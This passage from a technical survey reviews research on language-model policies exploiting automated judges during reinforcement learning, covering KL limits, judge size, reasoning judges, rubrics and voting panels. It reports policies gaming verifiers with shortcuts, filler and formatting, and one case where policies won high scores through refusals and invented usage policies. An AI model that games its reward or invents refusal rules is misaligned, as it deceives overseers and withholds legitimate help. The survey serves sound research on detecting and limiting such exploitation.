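Clipping limits how much the policy can learn from one batch. When a developer makes several updates from the same batch, the program compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote it. Under Lyu and colleagues' limits, a token in a well-scored rollout stops contributing once its probability has risen by 28%, and a token in a badly scored rollout stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. A token whose probability rose by the full 28% at every step would need 38 steps to go from one in a million to one in a hundred. A single large update can still overshoot the limit, and clipping does nothing if the developer makes only one update per batch.

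The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a KL penalty also slows the policy's movement away from the reference policy, so training may take more steps to reach a given KL. Lyu and colleagues used no penalty, while Deng and colleagues used coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. In very long runs, developers sometimes replace the reference policy used in the penalty, as in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). KL from the latest reference then no longer measures the distance from the original policy.

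The best penalty depends on the prompts. Cheng and colleagues trained on easy problems, which the starting policy solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, and on hard ones, which it solved in at most 6%. On the easy set, the policy did best with a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. On the hard set, these two terms made training unstable, so the researchers removed them. A developer who switches to harder prompts may also have to change the penalty, and both changes alter the optimization pressure per step.

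### How KL grows with steps

Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL grew roughly quadratically with the number of steps. This would be expected if every step moved the policy equally far in the same direction, because the distance √KL would then grow in proportion to the number of steps. If the steps went in random directions, KL itself would grow in proportion to the number of steps. Doubling a run would multiply KL by four in the first case and by two in the second.

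Even within Gao and colleagues' experiments, how fast KL from the starting policy grew depended on the model. After the same number of steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. PPO's training objective also discourages large changes from one recent policy to the next, and they note that this indirectly makes KL from the starting policy grow much more slowly if the code is well tuned.

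Several newer measurements show almost no growth in KL. In *GRPO-λ* (2025), a modified GRPO had a higher KL than ordinary GRPO, but its KL stayed fairly stable during training. The researchers attribute this mainly to a limit they placed on negative advantages. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) compares three versions of GRPO. In the plain version, KL rose, answers became extremely short, and reward soon collapsed. In the other two, which had a minimum answer length, reward increased while KL stayed close to zero.

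These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the recipes differ. But a developer who has measured KL against steps in one recipe can't use the same curve for another. A model can also keep changing while the curve is flat. In *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026), KL over the policy's answers stayed nearly flat under a fixed limit, while the probabilities the model assigned to the prompts kept drifting from their starting values.

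### The policy's own reasoning

Step and rollout counts also don't measure how much reasoning the policy does before it answers. A model that reasons for longer can consider and discard more candidate answers within one rollout. Deng and colleagues switched off their models' reasoning mode and capped answers at 1,536 tokens, which left little room for this.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested whether longer reasoning goes with more exploitation. They gave a range of models 1,000 logic puzzles at 20 levels of complexity. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the model's output gives each train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by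 name instead of finding a rule. A stricter verifier renames all the trains and cars and rechecks the same output, so a real rule still passes but a list of names fails. Helff and colleagues count an output as a shortcut if it passes the weak check but fails the strict one.

They ran GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. The percentages below are averages over the paper's four tiers of difficulty.

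| Reasoning effort | Tokens used | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 million | 55% | 0 |
| Medium | 4.9 million | 68% | 32 |
| High | 13.1 million | 80% | 84 |

Going from low to high effort gave about 250 more real solutions and 84 more shortcuts, so about a quarter of the additional outputs that passed the weak verifier were shortcuts. More reasoning mostly helped, but the share of shortcuts among the additional outputs rose from about 20% between low and medium effort to 31% between medium and high. If the three settings use the same weights, the number of training steps or rollouts can't explain the difference.

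Shortcuts also increased sharply with complexity. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Most came from the small GPT-5-nano, which took 368 with 6.2 million tokens. The full GPT-5 used 9.4 million tokens and took only 4. Reasoning length may therefore indicate pressure within one model, but it isn't a suitable scale for comparing different models.

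The models didn't see the verifier's verdicts during this test, so they could not use their reasoning to find the verifier's errors by trial and error. The reasoning more likely gave them more opportunity to use strategies that earlier training had reinforced. Models trained without reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers took no shortcuts, though Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Olmo 3 32B, an open model that did have such training, also took none. Its successor, Olmo 3.1, had more of this training and took 13 shortcuts.

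To test the cause directly, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, one against the weak verifier and one against the strict verifier. When the model was trained against the weak verifier, the rewards from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's reward then kept rising while the strict verifier's levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points, out of a maximum reward of 10. When the model was trained against the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

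This is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcuts, since the runs differed only in the verifier. There was only one run for each verifier, so it's unclear how much the onset at step 250 would vary between seeds. The strict reward levelled off without falling, so a definition of onset based on the peak of gold reward would give no clear step for this run. The control also shows that a better check can matter more than a larger judge, since the strict verifier only had to run the same output on a renamed puzzle.

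### Weights, selection and prompts

A developer can also put pressure on a judge by editing the policy's prompt and keeping the edits that raise the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with training the weights and with selecting among answers. In one production system, an edited prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% because it used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system was no more precise at identifying defects.

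Wahi distinguishes limits on the artifact, such as the number of edits or the length of a prompt, from limits on behaviour. A one-line instruction can change a model's answers far more than a long addition does. Step and rollout budgets have the same weakness as edit budgets, because they limit the work put into optimization but not the resulting change in behaviour. A cap on KL does limit that change, and so does a cap on n in best-of-n, because the formula gives an upper bound on KL for each n.

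Limiting KL also limits how much worse the judge's average error can become. Wahi shows that if the judge's error on any answer lies within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most M·√(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, the bound is a tenth of M. At 2 nats it equals M, the largest change possible, so it no longer helps. For best-of-n, the KL formula reaches 2 nats at n = 20.

Within that bound, the direction of the change matters more than its size. In one of Wahi's examples, a policy gives three equally bad answers equally often, and the judge correctly scores the first and third 0 but wrongly scores the second 1. Moving the policy to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 takes 0.28 nats and reduces the judge's average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Moving it instead to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 takes only 0.013 nats but increases the error to 0.40.

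A second example, with five possible answers, shows why none of the three methods is always the safest. When the judge overrated two rare answers, true reward under best-of-n rose from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, then fell to 0.10 by n = 1,000. A restricted method standing in for prompt editing couldn't concentrate on the rare answers and ended with a true reward of 0.60. When the judge instead overrated the most common answer, the restricted method easily exploited that error, and its true reward fell to 0.04. These calculations use invented distributions, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens in real systems.

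Developers often combine the methods, which makes the budgets harder to add up. They may edit a prompt, select the best of n answers generated with it, and then train the model on the selected answers. The best-of-n formula gives an upper bound on the divergence from the model with the edited prompt, but the edit may already have made an exploit common. KL divergences between successive stages don't simply add, so Wahi recommends testing the combined system even if the developer has tested each part.

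## Judge size and reasoning length

Researchers often increase the judge's scrutiny by using a larger model or by letting the judge write more before its verdict. They measure size by parameter count, the number of weights in the model. This count is public for open models, but many companies don't disclose it for their proprietary models. Parameter counts are also hard to compare when one judge is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

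A non-reasoning judge reads the prompt and the answer and immediately gives a score. A reasoning judge first writes an analysis, which may take a few dozen tokens or several thousand. Its reasoning length is the number of tokens it writes before the score.

A larger judge or longer reasoning could delay exploitation, lower the level at which it plateaus, or merely make the judge more accurate on a fixed set of labelled answers.

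### Larger judges

Wang compared three judges from the Qwen2.5 family on school math problems. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but no reference answer, and gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. The table shows results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. Onset is the step at which the fooled fraction h reaches 0.3.

| Judge size | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Onset | Plateau of h | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
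|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | step 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | step 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | step 49 | 0.37 | 33% |

The 7-billion-parameter judge delayed onset and lowered the plateau. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, onset with the three judges came at about 17, 23 and 45 steps, and the plateaus were 0.97, 0.65 and 0.41. Onset was not proportional to judge size. The table shows 9.3, 5.8 and 7.1 steps per billion parameters, and the difference in onset between the two smaller judges could be due to chance. Size isn't a reliable guide across families either, since judges of about 7 billion parameters from different families had very different plateaus.

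With the largest judge, the smaller policy was no better at step 150 than at the start. Training on the true answers didn't measurably improve that policy either, so this result isn't evidence against the judge.

Changing how the policy is trained can make up for a smaller judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes similar runs in which a 1.5-billion-parameter judge also saw the true answer. The policy still quickly fooled it by adding unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. When the researchers penalized large training gradients, a weaker judge gave the same result as a stronger judge without the penalty. So judge size alone doesn't determine how far a policy can safely be trained.

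Liu and colleagues ran longer experiments on open-ended requests. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model with about 120 billion parameters that scored answers from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Every judge had the same target, so comparing them is fairer than comparing off-the-shelf models.

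They trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, they regularly scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts with both the training judge and the gold judge.

With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually received the maximum proxy reward of 9, while their gold reward fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak in gold reward, much as Gao and colleagues had found for reward models. But by the end of training, every policy was severely exploiting its judge, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. None of the four KL penalty strengths tried with that judge prevented the exploitation.

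Both studies support a delay, but their results differ in the later stages. Wang's largest judge kept h to about 0.4, whereas all of Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges failed by the end. Wang's runs lasted only 150 to 250 steps, which may have been too short to show a slow later rise in h. The tasks also differ, and a judge of open-ended answers may have more kinds of exploitable error than a judge of math solutions.

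In creative writing, larger judges also let the policy improve further. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies with an online version of DPO. At each step, the policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks the better one, and training makes the policy more likely to write the winner. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the researchers had trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. They converted its choices into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds.

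A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 against a non-reasoning judge of its own size, 1,549 against an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 against a 14-billion-parameter one. Enlarging a judge can therefore raise the policy's peak rating even when the judge is already bigger than the policy. In a fit to all 16 runs, doubling the size of a non-reasoning judge was associated with 136 more points, enough to win about 69% of comparisons. The fit has six coefficients and only one run per configuration, so it describes these runs but gives little basis for predicting others.

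These ratings measure how good the policy became, but they are weak evidence about onset. The runs lasted about 460 steps, and these three peaked within the last 40. If gold reward would have kept rising with more training, the true peaks would have come after the runs ended.

Onset also depends on which errors a judge makes, and it can differ widely between judges of equal size. Wang and colleagues used the same 27-billion-parameter judge throughout and planted a different bias in each run. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting a bias toward certain words at step 116, toward a certain format at step 301, and toward self-praise at step 478. Two of their eight combinations of task and bias led to no exploitation. The spread may be smaller for a judge's natural errors, because the researchers added these biases by hand.

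### Longer reasoning

Liu and colleagues then trained judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters to reason. Each judge first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, a method called distillation. The researchers then used GRPO to reward scores close to the gold judge's. This second stage mainly reduced badly formatted outputs, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The policies again received nearly the maximum proxy reward, but this time their gold reward rose too, slowly until some point between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The judge's size still mattered: with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold reward peaked higher than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but it later declined.

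Liu and colleagues varied the reasoning length by having the gold judge reason at three levels of effort and training an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of traces. They measured agreement with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha, shown here multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens before the score | Agreement with the gold judge |
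|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

From low to medium effort, each doubling of reasoning length added about 2.8 points of agreement, but from medium to high it added only about 1.5. Training results also improved with judge effort. Policies trained against the low-effort judge gained proxy reward fastest and exploited it most severely. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they didn't match those trained against the high-effort judge.

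These judges differed in more than reasoning length. Each small judge learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, which may also be better when it is longer. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, about 125,000 compared with about 165,000 for the others, because the researchers dropped every example on which the gold judge's low-effort and high-effort scores differed.

Other results confirm that the content of a judge's training matters. Liu and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's traces. Policies exploited these judges in much the same way as the non-reasoning ones. Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without further training also produced little improvement. Writing out an analysis is therefore not enough to protect a judge from exploitation, so a token count can't serve as a general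 measure of scrutiny, though it is more informative for judges that learned to reason in the same way.

### When the gold judge is fooled

The rising gold reward was misleading, because it came from the refusals and invented usage policies described at the start. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it used this strategy consistently. They reworded the gold judge's instructions several times to target the strategy, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

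The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares each answer with a baseline model's in the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model.

The measured onset depends on the gold judge, because gold reward reveals an exploit only if the exploit doesn't also fool the gold judge. The researchers suspect that the policies learned their strategies around the sharp rise between steps 700 and 1,000. A careful human reader might have placed the onset there or earlier, even though the gold judge's scores were rising.

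This weakens the case for reasoning judges. The experiments show that policies trained against distilled judges learned to satisfy a larger model, but they don't show that the policies avoided exploitation. Distillation may even have helped exploits transfer from the small judge to the gold judge, because a small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning could also pick up its blind spots.

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They trained non-reasoning judges by showing them the correct verdicts and reasoning judges by GRPO, and compared them in eight pairings of policy size and judge size. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test set at every size, but policies trained against the non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of the eight pairings. Averaged over all eight, their peak was 126 points higher. They also lost less after the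 peak, falling by an average of 60 points by the end of the run, compared with 130 for policies trained against reasoning judges.

In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on different scales, so only their directions can be compared. Gold reward peaked sooner for larger policies. Against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, it peaked around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

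These results conflict less with Liu and colleagues' than they first appear to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges on correct verdicts alone, with no reasoning traces to imitate, just as Liu and colleagues trained the reasoning judges that failed. Rewarding only the verdict may teach a judge reasoning that works on its training examples but not on the unfamiliar answers a policy later produces. Raychev and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

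The choice of gold judge may also matter. Reasoning judges came out ahead in Liu and colleagues' study, where the gold judge reasons, and non-reasoning judges came out ahead in Raychev and colleagues' study, where it doesn't. In both studies, the winning judges may simply have shared more of the gold judge's preferences. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from the reasoning and non-reasoning judges' policies, and it chose the non-reasoning judge's policy in 42, close to an even split. That model also answered without reasoning, so it remains unknown how a gold judge that reasons would rank these policies.

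### Accuracy on fixed tests

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts how it will perform in training, though developers usually choose judges by it. The table compares five of Liu and colleagues' judges. The last column relies on the gold judge, so "no" means only that gold reward kept rising.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Exploited, according to gold reward |
|---|---|---|
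| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | yes |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, given rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | yes |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without traces | 86.0 | yes |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from traces | 85.9 | no |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from traces | 89.3 | no |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement but failed, while a reasoning judge less than a third of its size held up despite having the lowest. A developer using agreement alone would have picked the larger judge.

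Even among versions of one judge, the more accurate one can train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version saved after 300 steps was more accurate on the test set than the one saved after 250 steps (82.3% against 79.2%), but the earlier version trained a better policy.

An average error rate doesn't show whether a policy can learn to produce the errors. Suppose one judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers. It accepts a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so the policy still does best by being correct. Suppose a second judge accepts every wrong answer that opens with a certain confident phrase and makes no other errors. If such answers are 2% of the starting policy's answers, the second judge is 98% accurate on that set, compared with 90% for the first. But a policy that learns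 to use the phrase every time gets full reward without solving anything, and the judge's accuracy on its answers then falls toward zero.

Errors also differ in how much they change the policy. For a pair of answers, let Δ be the increase in the better answer's log-probability during training minus the increase in the worse answer's. DPO's loss is −log σ(βΔ) when the judge labels the pair correctly and −log σ(−βΔ) when it doesn't, where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The gradients of the two losses differ by β∇Δ, so a wrong label does more damage when ∇Δ is large, meaning that a small change in the weights has a large effect on Δ. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore move the policy in quite different directions. Raychev and colleagues suggest that this may explain their results, though they couldn't measure it in their runs.

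The problem also occurs outside language models. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, notes that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to a poor policy after optimization. Wang cites an experiment in which policies exploited even the more accurate of several math judges, especially after fine-tuning.

Accuracy is still relevant. In Wang's runs, the judges that accepted fewer wrong answers at the start also had later onsets and lower plateaus. But those judges came from one family, had no special training and answered in the same way. Test accuracy seems most useful for comparing judges this similar, and least useful when a developer has changed how a judge was trained or whether it reasons.

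### Weak and strong rubric judges

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared a weak judge with a strong one in their rubric experiments. The runs described at the start used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The researchers repeated the training with gpt-oss-120b and otherwise identical settings, and did the same with about 20,000 science prompts. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both fields. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for gpt-oss-120b.

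The main measure, the incorrect-credit rate, is the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. The researchers calculate it every 25 steps, using the rubric's weights. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead tracks all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects, including those credited earlier. Counting only new credits shows more directly what the policy is currently learning.

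Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. HealthBench performance also held up through the end of training. The stronger judge thus reduced exploitation and may have delayed its growth beyond the end of these runs, which lasted about 475 steps.

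A judge that often credits criteria by mistake will produce incorrect new credits even if the policy hasn't adapted to it, so the starting rates don't show that the policy is exploiting the judge. The rise during training is better evidence of exploitation, though each configuration had only one run.

The experiment can't separate the effect of judge size from that of reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o-mini's size, and gpt-oss-120b is both a reasoning model and a mixture of experts. GPT-4o-mini failed even though both judges had to write a short explanation before each verdict. Both judges credited criteria when an answer met only part of a requirement, implied something it should have stated, or merely touched on the right topic, but GPT-4o-mini did so about seven times as often as the stronger judge.

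The two judges differed only modestly when checked against human experts on a fixed test, despite the large difference between them in training. On a scale from 0 to 100 that averages performance on met and unmet criteria, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so gpt-oss-120b was about as good as the panel that checked it. The panel may have missed errors that it shared with gpt-oss-120b.

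Mahmoud and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 policies of three sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) on the medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The larger policies earned more reward from the panel but were no less prone to exploit the judge. For all three, the incorrect-credit rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the strong judge, so the policy's size might still matter there.

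### A signal for when to stop

Calling three frontier models at every check is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a stopping signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They calculated the policy's average log-probability per token for these answers, with and without the rubric in the prompt. The self-internalization gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it.

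If the averages were −0.7 nats per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap would be −0.2. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The size of the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the same policy without it, rather than between the policy and its starting point.

The gap kept closing with the strong judge, but with the weak judge it stopped closing midway through training and then levelled off or widened again, while proxy reward kept rising almost to the end. Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. They peaked together at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter medical policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter one. For the 32-billion-parameter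 policy, the gap peaked at step 325, 75 steps before the panel's reward did.

Stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the peak of proxy reward. The difference is small because the panel reward had mostly flattened rather than collapsed. A developer would also have to train past the gap's peak to recognize it. The peak shows when the policy stops learning what the rubric specifies, so it doesn't replace a measure of the judge's scrutiny, and it can't reveal a problem with the rubric itself.

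### What the rubric leaves out

Problems of this kind remained even with the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained against gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

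The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on accuracy or things to avoid. Training raised the share of "should contain" criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations. To test whether the weighting was the cause, someone would have to change the weights and train again.

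A stronger judge still helped. Without rubrics, the panel's overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine after training against GPT-4o-mini, but by 0.95 after training against gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. But even a judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would reward an answer for adding a required fact and deduct nothing for an error the rubric doesn't mention. More parameters or longer reasoning can't remove that incentive while the judge scores only what the rubric lists. If exploitation includes gains of this kind, the safe pressure P\*(S) levels off as scrutiny grows, and a developer who wants to train for longer has to change the rubric.

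## Repeated judgments, critiques and debate rounds

A developer who keeps the same judge can still increase the scrutiny each answer gets. The judge can score the answer several times, and training can use the average. It can write new criteria and a new critique before each score, so the scores rest on different considerations. Or another model can argue against the answer before the judge decides. Verdicts, critiques and debate turns are easy to count, so any of them could serve as a unit of scrutiny if adding more of them reliably delayed exploitation of the judge.

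### Averaging verdicts

Suppose a judge scores an answer m times, each score has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

(1/m²)·[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Only the second term shrinks as m grows. If ρ = 0.5, going from one verdict to eight cuts the variance from σ² to 0.5625σ², or by about 44%, and adding more verdicts can never cut it by more than half. The table gives the remaining variance as a fraction of σ².

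| Verdicts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

When all the verdicts come from one judge, their errors are correlated because the judge overrates some answers on every reading. Its error on answer y is b(y) + e, where b(y) is its average error over all the verdicts it might give on y, and e varies from one verdict to the next. Across many answers, the correlation ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from b. Averaging many verdicts shrinks e toward zero but does not change b(y).

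A policy gains reward by moving toward answers with a high b(y). Averaging eight verdicts instead of using one doesn't weaken that incentive, because each answer's expected reward stays the same. It only makes the reward less noisy, which can help the exploit. Suppose the judge accepts a certain wrong answer 90% of the time and the correct answer 80% of the time. With one verdict each, the wrong answer gets the higher score in 18% of comparisons and the correct one in 8%, and the rest are ties. With eight averaged verdicts each, the wrong answer wins 58% of comparisons and the correct one 17%. If noise had been slowing the policy down, more verdicts could make onset earlier.

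A majority vote changes the expected reward. With nine independent votes, an answer that the judge accepts 30% of the time passes 10% of the time, and one that it accepts 60% of the time passes 73%. Majority voting therefore makes exploits that the judge usually catches less likely to pass, and those it usually misses more likely.

### Panels of different judges

Using different models as judges should lower ρ, but often not by much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Because m correlated judges reduce variance as much as m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones, these nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and an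 unlimited number with the same ρ would be equivalent to only 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for simulated independent judges with the same error patterns. Established methods of combining votes, such as weighting them by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated judges.

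Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open models with two prompts each. Those ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. More capable judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better answer in 91% to 93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small judges to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate than a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). The effective number of judges is therefore a measure of scrutiny only when combined with their individual accuracy.

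Both studies used fixed sets of examples. A policy in training moves toward answers that the panel accepts, including wrong ones that most judges overrate, so the judges' errors on its answers are probably more correlated than on a fixed set.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel of evaluators in training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school math problems. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked if the solution was correct. With the policy's own current weights as the evaluator, accuracy rose above 90% but collapsed late in training, as the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be right. They then averaged the log-probabilities from the policy and three other models. This reward was smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the policy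 found phrasings that got a "Yes" from most of the evaluators. Averaging logarithms is fairly strict, since one evaluator that gives "Yes" a very low probability can pull the average far down. Showing the evaluator the true answer on just 1% of the prompts worked much better, with only a slight decline in accuracy.

Shared errors can also make a panel reject good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. The judges tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only twelve such capitals that the policy already knew, and a majority vote of five judges, set to be strict, rejected ten or eleven of those twelve answers. After training, the policies refused at least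 85% of new questions about former-state capitals they had known before. The panel's shared doubt about a dozen answers was enough to change the policies' behaviour on a whole category, even though the policies weren't exploiting the judges.

### Sampling principles and critiques

Asking for different critiques might make the verdicts less alike. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge built from a Gemma model. For each request, it writes its own principles for a good answer, critiques the candidate answers by those principles, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. The researchers trained it partly with GRPO, rewarding it when it gave the highest score to the answer labelled best.

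To apply more scrutiny, they sample several sets of principles and critiques, shuffle the order of the answers each time, and add up the scores. Eight samples give totals between 8 and 80, so the sum can separate answers that would tie on a ten-point scale. They also trained a filter, the meta reward model, to predict whether a critique had reached the right verdict. When they use it, they add up only the scores from the half of the samples it rates highest. The table shows overall performance on several judging benchmarks, in percent.

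| Samples | All samples added | Filtered samples added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain comes early, as the variance formula would suggest. The first seven extra samples add 2.7 points and the next 24 add only 0.4. The 2.7-point gain is partly due to the baseline being one randomly sampled verdict. When the same judge always chose the most probable next token, a single verdict scored 69.9, only 0.7 points below the score with eight samples. Having the judge write principles made a larger difference, as a version without them scored 68.0 with eight samples.

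The filter also helped more than extra votes did, since eight filtered samples beat 32 unfiltered ones. When it kept only the best-rated sample out of 32, the judge scored 71.5, still better than the sum of all 32. The filter learned from labels of which critiques were right, so it adds information that averaging can't. But the filter also makes errors, and a policy might learn to write answers that attract critiques the filter rates too highly.

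Voting can't help if every critique misses the same flaw. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Think-RM* that this often happens on subtle tasks, because critiques of a few hundred tokens are too shallow to catch flaws such as one false statement in an otherwise fluent answer. Their judge, which reasons at length to reach a single verdict, outperformed a voting judge by 8% on a difficult benchmark.

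These are all accuracy results on fixed tests, which can be a poor guide to how a judge holds up in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues left reinforcement learning with their judge to future work. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek has since reported a generative reward model for hard-to-verify tasks in DeepSeek-V4, but developers often document such practices only in part. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes policies trained for 100 GRPO steps against several frozen judges of this general type, but every judge had the same budget, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of drawing more samples. No one appears to have tested whether sampling more critiques delays onset.

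### Adding an opposing critic

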